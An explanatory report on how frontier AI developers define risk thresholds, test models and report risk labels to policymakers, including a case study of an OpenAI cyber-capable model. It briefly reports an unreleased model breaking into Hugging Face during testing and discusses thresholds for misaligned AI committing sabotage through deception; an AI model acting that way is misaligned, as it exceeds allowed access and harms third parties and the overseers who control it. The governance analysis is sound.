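# How AI developers report frontier model risk levels and evaluation results to policymakers

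## The steps from a test to a public statement

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that develop these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. They then report the results, which most outsiders see summarized in a word or two.

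Developers describe risk with labels and verdicts. A risk label indicates whether the developer judges that a model has reached a defined level of ability. OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical", and Anthropic uses codes such as "CB-1". A risk verdict, such as "very low" or "low", is the developer's statement of the overall risk that remains after its precautions. A model can therefore have the label "High" and the verdict "low" at the same time.

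Each developer sets out its rules in a safety framework, a published policy that defines levels of dangerous ability and what the company will do when a model reaches one. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, describes two promises that these policies share. The company names in advance the abilities that would make it too dangerous to continue without more protection, and it promises to add that protection, or to stop, if a model turns out to have them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

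### From threat model to publication

The work starts with a threat model, which describes a plausible path from an AI model to a catastrophe, including who would cause it, what they lack today, and what the model would supply. The three threat models METR found most often across the frameworks were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's framework also covers harmful manipulation of people, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's do not list it. The absence of a manipulation label on an OpenAI model is therefore not evidence of whether that model is good at manipulation.

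The next step is the dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. According to METR, Anthropic measured how accurately Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered a public set of biology questions and how well it automated the work of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic also ran uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with ordinary resources such as web search. These results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, budget and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Poor elicitation can lead testers to underestimate what a model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its page of policy updates that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought a serious underestimate was unlikely.

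The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. This is difficult because a test yields a score, such as "70% of questions correct", while a threshold usually describes what people could do with the model, for instance whether someone with an undergraduate science degree could get significant help in making a weapon. The score can't be converted into an answer by calculation, so someone has to argue for what it implies. A few companies avoid part of the problem by relying on numerical benchmarks (METR names xAI and Magic), but they then have to justify why a particular score indicates danger. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed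 a threshold.

People inside the company make the decision. Anthropic says its subject experts draft the periodic risk assessments that its policy requires, colleagues check the drafts for weak methods and missing evidence, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then send the decision and the internal criticism to the company's board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival systems already pose much of the same risk. Anthropic usually seeks comments from outside experts too, but it can go ahead without their agreement.

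The decision produces a risk label, which obliges the developer to apply safeguards that reduce harm from a capable model. These include training the model to refuse certain requests, running classifiers (smaller programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones), limiting who has access, monitoring use, and protecting the model's files from theft. In the OpenAI framework that METR quotes, a "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development. The developer then judges what risk remains with the safeguards in place, states that judgement as a risk verdict, and publishes it.

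OpenAI's Astra model went through much of this sequence in the summer of 2026, though not in the usual order. The company first announced that Astra might reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI wrote that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that one safeguard, a new and costly form of monitoring, had been applied to all of Astra's tool use since 7 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI settled on "Critical".

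The same article gives an example of an early mistake affecting later steps. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not running that monitoring on the model at the time because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

### Capability, safeguards and residual risk

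Readers of these statements can easily confuse three quantities: what the model can do, how strong the safeguards are, and the residual risk, which is what remains after safeguards (Anthropic's policy calls it "leftover risk"). Most thresholds concern only capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains why in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Aviation regulators can set a limit on risk itself, such as a probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have long records and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. AI developers have neither, so they set thresholds for capability, which the Forum calls "an indirect proxy for risk" but one that developers can more easily measure.

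A hypothetical example shows how much the proxy can differ from what it stands for. Suppose a company releases a model called Heron 1 and, six months later, the much more capable Heron 2. Each year, 1,000 people try to misuse the company's model for the same kind of attack. An attempt succeeds only if it gets past the safeguards and the model's help is good enough. Heron 1 has weak safeguards, but its help is rarely useful. The company adds a good classifier for Heron 2.

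| | Heron 1 | Heron 2 | Heron 2, classifier not running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Share of those in which the help is good enough | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected successes per year | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Capability rose tenfold from Heron 1 to Heron 2, but the residual risk did not change. The company can truthfully label Heron 2 "High", a label Heron 1 did not have, and still truthfully keep its verdict at "low". Someone who sees only the label will wrongly think the world has become more dangerous, while someone who sees only the verdict will miss that a safeguard failure would now have worse consequences, as the last column shows. The residual risk is unchanged only as long as the classifier keeps working. If all the safeguards failed, all 1,000 attempts would get through, producing 10 successes with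 Heron 1 and 100 with Heron 2. With Heron 2, losing the classifier alone would produce 10.

Real developers do not have numbers like these, and multiplying them oversimplifies the risk. Attackers skilled enough to get past a classifier are probably also better at using what they get, and a thief who steals the model's files faces no classifier. But the last column has a real counterpart. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure Anthropic made in August 2026. The company first released models behind classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 it did not run those classifiers on a large body of contractor conversations. The models' abilities did not change during those eleven months, so no capability label could have revealed that the safeguards were weaker than an outsider would have assumed.

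When a developer reports residual risk, it can mean the absolute risk from its systems or only the marginal risk, which is what its systems add to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The marginal risk can be small even when the absolute risk is large. Anthropic has committed to reporting the absolute level and to acknowledging when it considers that level significant even if its own contribution is limited.

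### The documents

The safety framework comes first and contains no results. It sets out the thresholds and promises that readers can use to check everything that follows, to the extent that its wording is precise enough.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and risk judgements. It covers one model, or a few released together, so it is the natural place to look for the evidence behind a risk label.

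A Risk Report is Anthropic's periodic assessment of risk across all its models, which its policy has required since February 2026. Anthropic commits to one every three to six months. Each covers every publicly deployed model, plus any internal model that the company judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. The company must describe the threat models, the evidence on capabilities and behaviour, and the safeguards, then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The first one, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), opens its chapter on sabotage by AI systems with the threat model before turning to what the models can do. The information may be up to 30 days old on publication. The August report, published on the 14th, covered the period to 15 July, exactly 30 days earlier.

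Anthropic allows itself to remove material from the public version of a Risk Report for reasons that include legal limits, trade secrets, public safety and privacy, and it promises to disclose that it made each cut. At least 200 employees see the full text. Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public does, and their conclusions can differ from the company's. Anthropic supplied non-public material for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, in which METR wrote that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

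Last, the developer sends a confidential filing to a regulator. The filing need not use the same terms as the public documents. Anthropic's policy, for example, uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and the company handles legal definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance documents. A legislative aide who reads both may therefore find that the phrase covers different events in each.

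### The readers and their decisions

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, argues that greater transparency can help consumers, the public and future policymakers make better-informed decisions. These decisions differ a good deal, and so do the quantities relevant to them.

Legislators decide whether to impose new duties on developers, and on which developers. Information about capability is probably the most useful to them, since an ability that appears in one company's well-guarded model may soon appear in another company's model with weaker protection. Regulators have the narrower task of judging whether a particular developer has done what the law and its own framework require, so they need evidence about safeguards. Government safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models themselves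 and must choose which results to check and which dangers to bring to ministers. A risk label without the details of the test gives them little help with those choices.

Journalists decide what is news, and members of the public mostly depend on that choice when they decide whether to use a product or press for regulation. According to The Next Web, most outlets covering Anthropic's August report led with the company's change in its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, from "very low" in February to "low". That change was a single word in a summary. The Next Web's own reporter thought the months without classifiers were more serious, but finding them required reading as far as the report's fourth section.

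### Chronology

- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind.
- **December 2023:** OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework.
- **May 2024:** Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to write frameworks of their own.
- **July 2025:** The EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, with commitments on frameworks and risk tiers.
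- **2025:** California enacts Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic rewrites its policy and introduces Risk Reports.
- **August 2026:** OpenAI announces that it is rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

The companies' voluntary policies came before the laws and shaped them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes these policies as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

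Companies can also change the substance of their frameworks, as Anthropic has. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to promise the latter unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A statement that a model complies with Anthropic's policy therefore meant something different in 2025 from what it means now, and a reader needs to know which version it refers to.

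## What each developer's risk labels mean

OpenAI's "High", Anthropic's "CB-1" and a Google DeepMind "Critical Capability Level" each mark a point at which the company thinks a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. The companies set these thresholds separately, for partly different dangers, and each company has since moved some of its own. A reader therefore needs to know the company, the area of risk and the date of the framework to interpret a label.

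### OpenAI: from four tiers to two

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, staff graded each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. They graded it both before and after safeguards. The company could release a model only if its grade after safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that grade was high or below. At that time, "high" was a grade of risk, and better safeguards could lower it.

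OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the beta in April of that year, has only two labels, High and Critical. Both describe capability, so better safeguards don't lower a model's label. OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" because, it said, they played no practical part in its preparedness work. But they had some use for outsiders, because a move from low to medium publicly showed that models were getting closer to the High threshold. Now a model has no label until it reaches High.

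OpenAI's two remaining levels, High and Critical, cover only "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. High means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by making a known type of attack easier or more common. Critical means that a model poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

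OpenAI then defines both levels for each of three areas. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives "novices", meaning people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI compares this help with the tools available in 2021, so the threshold doesn't rise as search engines and rival chatbots improve. A model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could use connected laboratory equipment to carry out the whole process of making a biological weapon with no person involved.

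In AI self-improvement, High means that the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had gained a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means that the model can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this if a research agent was better than any human scientist, or if models advanced by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months.

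In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks. It might do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. For Critical, OpenAI sets two conditions, and either is enough:

- With tools, the model can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention. (A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.)
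- The model can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

The two conditions require different skills. A model that can write an exploit for almost any browser might fail to carry out an operation that lasts a week, and so meet only the first condition. Another might meet only the second by getting into a hardened network through a new combination of stolen passwords and badly configured servers, without finding any unknown flaws. When OpenAI gave Astra the Critical label, its summary matched the first condition and described expert tests of exploits against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI did not say in the summary whether Astra also met the second condition. Taking "Critical" to mean that Astra can plan and run a campaign from a one-line instruction assumes more than OpenAI claimed.

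OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has reached the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study. It weighs all the evidence and does not have to follow the scores. It makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject them. A committee of the board oversees the process.

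### What OpenAI must do after applying a label

OpenAI's requirements for a model rated High depend on the risk area, so policymakers need to know the area as well as the rating. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release, plus security controls to protect the model. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model misbehaving, which must be in place before large-scale use inside the company. For self-improvement, it requires only the security controls.

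If a model reaches Critical in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not specified them, and it wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level.

Astra reached the Critical level before OpenAI had set a standard for the safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted the largest on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. The announcement describes the necessary safeguards, and OpenAI can argue that this supplied the missing standard. But the company wrote that description with a particular model waiting for release.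 Outsiders could not have known the standard beforehand, though letting them know it is much of the point of having a framework.

OpenAI can also relax its requirements in response to a competitor's release. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause in the April 2025 framework that applies if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards in that area, but it must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. A model could therefore keep the label "High" while its safeguards became weaker.

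### Which OpenAI text is in force

OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an August post that the press reported as a rewrite of the framework. The company wanted to bring monitoring, alignment work and security together across training and deployment, and to better reflect what future models can do.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early November 2026. Its *Safety* news page listed a revised Model Spec (OpenAI's rules for how models should behave) and several other posts between 7 October and 9 November, but no new framework. The 1 September announcement about Astra linked to the April 2025 version. The definitions above therefore still seem to apply, although OpenAI considers them due for revision.

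Two OpenAI papers give some indication of what a revision might look like. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, OpenAI argued that it should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. The approach is based on the safety case, an organised argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable, which engineers already use in aviation and nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes protections for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and defences against misuse and misalignment on release. If the next framework follows this pattern, the labels may matter less than they do now.

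OpenAI also has a second framework in force, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. In it, OpenAI warns that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. It also covers more dangers, including harmful manipulation, while the Preparedness Framework has had no tier for persuasion since April 2025. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is therefore the better source for officials who want to know what OpenAI does about manipulation.

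### Anthropic: from safety levels to four thresholds

Anthropic built its first policy, in September 2023, around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, ASL-2 for those showing early signs of dangerous abilities, and ASL-3 for those that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic planned to define the higher levels later.

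In October 2024 Anthropic separated capabilities from protections, which its levels had combined. Capability thresholds now described what a model could do, and the ASLs became standards for protection. When a model reached certain thresholds, Anthropic had to upgrade to the ASL-3 Security Standard, the ASL-3 Deployment Standard or both. Its deployment plans had four layers: limits on access, classifiers that check conversations as they happen, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the safeguards. From then on, "ASL-3" referred to the protections Anthropic had put in place and indicated only indirectly what the model could do.

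The thresholds became harder to apply as models improved. One of them, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, which was no longer organised around safety levels.

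Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite in an accompanying post. The science of evaluation had not produced the clear answers that the old scheme needed, so for long periods nobody could show whether models were dangerous. Governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Anthropic also doubted that a single company could, without help, achieve the protections required at the higher levels, especially those against theft by well-resourced states.

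Version 3.0 has four thresholds:

- **Non-novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-1).** The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
- **Novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2).** In the February wording, the model can significantly help better-resourced groups with expert support to create weapons whose damage could go far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.
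- **Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on the AI system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has enough capacity for independent action and deception that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research and development.** AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. For AI research itself, the mark is two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in a single year.

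The threshold for misaligned systems depends on how a company uses a model as well as on the model's capabilities. A company could push a model across the threshold without new training by giving it wider access to the company's computer systems and checking its work less. Pre-release tests could not detect that change, which is one reason for a periodic report that covers models already in use.

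Crossing a threshold also no longer triggers a named set of protections, as it did under the old scheme. Instead, Anthropic has to address the danger in its Risk Reports.

### Google DeepMind: levels and alerts

Google DeepMind uses the term Critical Capability Level (CCL) for a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company does nothing to reduce it. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets CCLs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also describes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

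Most of these definitions depend on expected harm. A model reaches the first cyber level, "Cyber Uplift 1", if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. It reaches the manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. The two AI research levels cover AI that has already made progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and AI that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

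Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold for its "early warning" evaluations below each critical capability level (CCL). This safety margin is meant to ensure that a model triggers the alert before it could reach the CCL. A model can therefore fall between the two. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift 1 but not the CCL. A reader who skims such a report could easily mistake the alert for the CCL, or dismiss it because the model hasn't reached the CCL. OpenAI's preset test scores serve a similar purpose, but OpenAI has no public label for a model that has passed those scores without reaching the capability threshold.

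Google DeepMind has to prepare a response to an alert. If a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL) for misuse, the company has to make a safety case, and one of its governance bodies has to accept the case before general release.

### Why the labels do not form one scale

| Label | What it describes | Who decides | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: low, medium, high, critical | Risk, before and after safeguards | Leadership, subject to the board | Release only at medium or below after safeguards; develop further only at high or below |
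| OpenAI, since April 2025: High | Capability | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Add security controls; in biology and cybersecurity, also safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, since April 2025: Critical | Capability | As for High | Halt development until it has specified a Critical standard; apply safeguards during development |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026: ASL-3 | Safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Meet the ASL-3 standard for security, deployment or both |
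| Anthropic, since February 2026: CB-1, CB-2 and two others | Capability; for misaligned systems, also access and reliance | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Explain the threat, safeguards and remaining risk in Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind: alert threshold | A test result close to a capability level | Company governance bodies | Prepare a response |
| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Level | Capability, before safeguards | Company governance bodies | Make a safety case before general release |

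OpenAI's "High" in biology and Anthropic's "CB-1" are about as similar as any two companies' labels. Both concern people with basic technical training and existing weapons. But CB-1 depends on whether the weapon could do catastrophic damage, while High depends on whether the model's help is meaningful compared with the tools of 2021. A model that was quite useful for making a well-known poison of limited reach could therefore be High without reaching CB-1. Anthropic's numbering is also misleading, because CB-2 involves different attackers and weapons from CB-1 and is not a later stage of the same ability.

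OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk labels can't be compared on cybersecurity, because none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks. An Anthropic model can't receive a counterpart to OpenAI's "Critical" label, however good it is at breaking into computers. A legislator comparing the two companies' labels in September 2026 would have seen one Critical cyber model at OpenAI and none at Anthropic, even if the models were equally capable.

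The mismatch is easier to see in the thresholds for AI research, because Anthropic and OpenAI give numbers. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's measure for Critical is a generational improvement in a fifth of the usual time, or five times the pace. Its example is the step from its o1 model to o3 shrinking to four weeks, which implies that the step took about twenty weeks in 2024. If AI systems tripled the pace at all three companies, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold. OpenAI would still be short of Critical on that measure, though it would very probably be at High. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether three times counts as "substantially" faster. The same speedup could therefore easily lead to three different announcements. The comparison is rough, because the companies use different baseline years and OpenAI's alternative sign of Critical,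 a superhuman research agent, might come sooner.

METR observes that each company's policy is unique and reflects its own approach to managing risk. Companies have good reasons to differ, since they disagree about which dangers are most pressing, and a common scale fixed in 2023 would have locked in some poor definitions. But these differences mean readers can't use the labels to rank models from two companies.

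OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower score means better prediction. OpenAI calls it the closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity scores would be much easier to compare than labels like "High" and "CB-1", provided that everyone measured them on the same text. But perplexity measures general ability, and two models with equal scores could differ a great deal in how much they help someone make a weapon. It might work as a trigger for closer examination, but it couldn't replace the labels for particular dangers.

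### How the definitions move

Anthropic changed two of its four thresholds between its Risk Reports of February and August 2026. The first change, in April, was to the threshold for automated research. Anthropic explained that readers could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the speed at which AI capabilities as a whole improve. It chose the second meaning and said the edit did not significantly change the policy.

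The two readings can lead to very different conclusions. If AI tools let every researcher do twice as much work but the laboratory had no more computing power for experiments, researchers would queue for the same machines, and overall progress might rise by only a third. This laboratory would have crossed the threshold on the productivity reading but would still be far below it on the reading that Anthropic chose. Anthropic may well have meant this all along, but its choice raised the threshold for anyone who had understood the sentence the other way.

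The second change came on 26 May, when Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The summary on its updates page gives no further detail, but the company also publishes a redline, a marked copy that shows the altered wording. Because both thresholds changed between the February and August reports, Anthropic was answering a different question about each one in August than in February.

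Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, explains such edits less charitably, saying that companies rewrite a threshold when one of their models gets near it. He made related criticisms of OpenAI in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, written as thezvi. He objected that the April 2025 version of the framework downgraded or excluded key areas of risk, and warned that the official list of changes was incomplete. He also noted that other laboratories do some of the same things.

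The dates partly support his objection. Anthropic admitted that it was struggling to rule out AI R&D-4, and two weeks later it removed that threshold from its policy. In an earlier case, on 14 May 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic called the change minor, but it meant that the model had to meet a lower standard than the one in force at the start of the month.

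Other facts fit his explanation less well. Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold required Anthropic to make a case about the risk from misaligned models. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 before rewriting its policy. So the company did not use the new policy to avoid that work. OpenAI did not change its definition of Critical when Astra approached it. The two conditions in the September 2026 announcement match those of April 2025 almost word for word.

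The direction of a change is better evidence of a company's motive than its timing. The timing fits either an innocent clarification or a self-serving one, because people discover that a threshold is vague when a model comes close enough for the wording to matter, which is also when the company has the most to gain from a convenient reading. If a company's clarifications almost always make a threshold harder to reach, or a safeguard standard easier to meet, an innocent explanation becomes less likely with each one. The April edit to the research threshold and the May 2025 edit to the security standard both went in the company's favour, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

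A developer could address most of the suspicion with little extra work by publishing its judgement under both the old and new wording for one reporting cycle after each change. If a model falls below both thresholds, the change made no difference to its label, and if it falls between them, policymakers can see exactly how the change affected the label.

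## Labels given when danger cannot be ruled out

Tests of dangerous abilities are often inconclusive, so a developer may not know whether its model has reached a threshold, even a precise one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by introducing stronger safeguards. A developer gives a model a precautionary label when it cannot rule out a dangerous ability but has not shown that the model has it. Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex all received such labels, and OpenAI first tightened its controls on Astra for the same reason.

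### What a failed test proves

When a model fails to break into an up-to-date web browser without help, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. A failure is therefore much weaker evidence than a success, which shows that the model can do the task. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

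Testers usually need a task that is easier than the real threat to rule out an ability, so that a model that fails the task would almost certainly be unable to carry out the threat. OpenAI reasoned this way about the Critical level in biology. In one test, Astra received laboratory measurements for about half of a set of mutations in a well-studied human protein and had to predict the rest. That is a much narrower problem than designing a dangerous new agent, so OpenAI took a low score as a sign that the model lacked the more serious ability. Astra fell short of OpenAI's provisional thresholds on this test and three others, and the company concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology.

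Passing a capability test does not prove that a model has reached a given risk level. For the High level in biology, OpenAI ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, and Astra passed the company's thresholds on three. But answering questions about a failed experiment is different from guiding a novice through a real one, and OpenAI wrote that laboratory studies of how much a model helps people might still change its conclusion. The company no longer had evidence that Astra fell short of High, but it also had no proof that Astra had reached that level, so it treated the model as High "precautionarily".

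OpenAI also scores these tests to give an upper estimate of a model's ability, which a developer needs if it wants to rule that ability out. On one set of questions about hands-on knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly, below the experts' 80%, but it refused to answer many of the others. OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%, above the experts' score. The 90% figure would be poor evidence that the model had demonstrated the ability.

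The policy Anthropic followed in 2025 included a similar burden of proof. The company had to adopt the higher standard of protection if a model reached a threshold, or if it had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

### How much doubt is enough

No test can completely rule out a hidden dangerous ability, so a developer that labelled every model it could not fully clear would label them all. It needs to decide how likely the ability must be before it applies the label, which it can do by comparing the harm from labelling a model that lacks the ability with the harm from failing to label one that has it.

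Suppose the developer thinks there is a probability p that the model has the ability. Labelling a model that lacks it costs C_over, which includes delayed sales, engineering work and the trouble caused to honest users whose requests the safeguards block. Leaving the label off a model that has the ability costs C_under, the expected harm from running it with too little protection. On average, then, applying the label costs (1 − p) × C_over, and leaving it off costs p × C_under. The label is the cheaper choice when

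p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If needless caution costs 1 unit and a missed danger costs 20, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 5%.

In this example, a needless label does 1 unit of harm and a missed dangerous model does 20. If a developer has 100 models, each with a 10% chance of having the dangerous ability, labelling them all will produce about 90 needless labels, for 90 units of harm. Labelling none will miss about 10 dangerous models, for 200 units. The developer therefore does less harm by labelling them all, even though about nine in ten labels will be wrong. If the chance were only 2%, labelling them all would do about 98 units of harm and labelling none about 40, so the developer should label none.

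A sensible policy therefore normally produces some false alarms. If all of a developer's precautionary labels turned out to be right, the developer would probably be waiting too long to apply them.

The cut-off also depends on whose losses the developer counts. The company bears most of the losses from needless caution, while people outside it would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger. If the company in this example counted only a tenth of that harm, its C_under would fall from 20 to 2 and its cut-off would rise from 5% to 33%. A regulator and a developer who weigh that harm differently could therefore disagree about the label even if they agree about every test result.

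The formula simplifies the choice by treating it as final. A developer can also restrict a model for a few weeks while it runs better tests, which is roughly what OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI gave no probability when it announced its doubts, so outsiders could not tell what cut-off it used, if any.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI first concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, roughly the ability to attack well-defended systems without human guidance. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI based it on expert assessments and on internal evaluations from the previous few days, which it called preliminary. The evaluations had shown large advances in cybersecurity and in agentic coding, where a model writes and runs software largely by itself.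 OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

OpenAI brought in stricter controls at this point but did not yet apply the label. Over the next few weeks, it changed its wording and what it was holding back.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI's wording on Astra and Critical | What OpenAI was holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "cannot rule out" | Internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter security controls |
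| 18 August | "may meet" | Many Astra workloads that it had not yet moved to more secure systems; its largest planned training run |
| 1 September | "meets" | Some smaller experimental training runs; advanced cybersecurity uses, except for a small group of testers |

OpenAI also delayed the release. A White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company had voluntarily told the administration about the planned delay, so at least part of the government learned of the problem from OpenAI.

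By September OpenAI had several kinds of evidence. It had run automated benchmarks, but it worried that Astra had seen some of the older security flaws during training, so it built a new benchmark from recently disclosed ones. While working on that benchmark, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI's experts also watched the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, without suggesting how to do it. An outside security company, Irregular, ran its own tests. OpenAI's 1 September announcement does not date the individual tests, so the company may already have had some of these results on 7 August.

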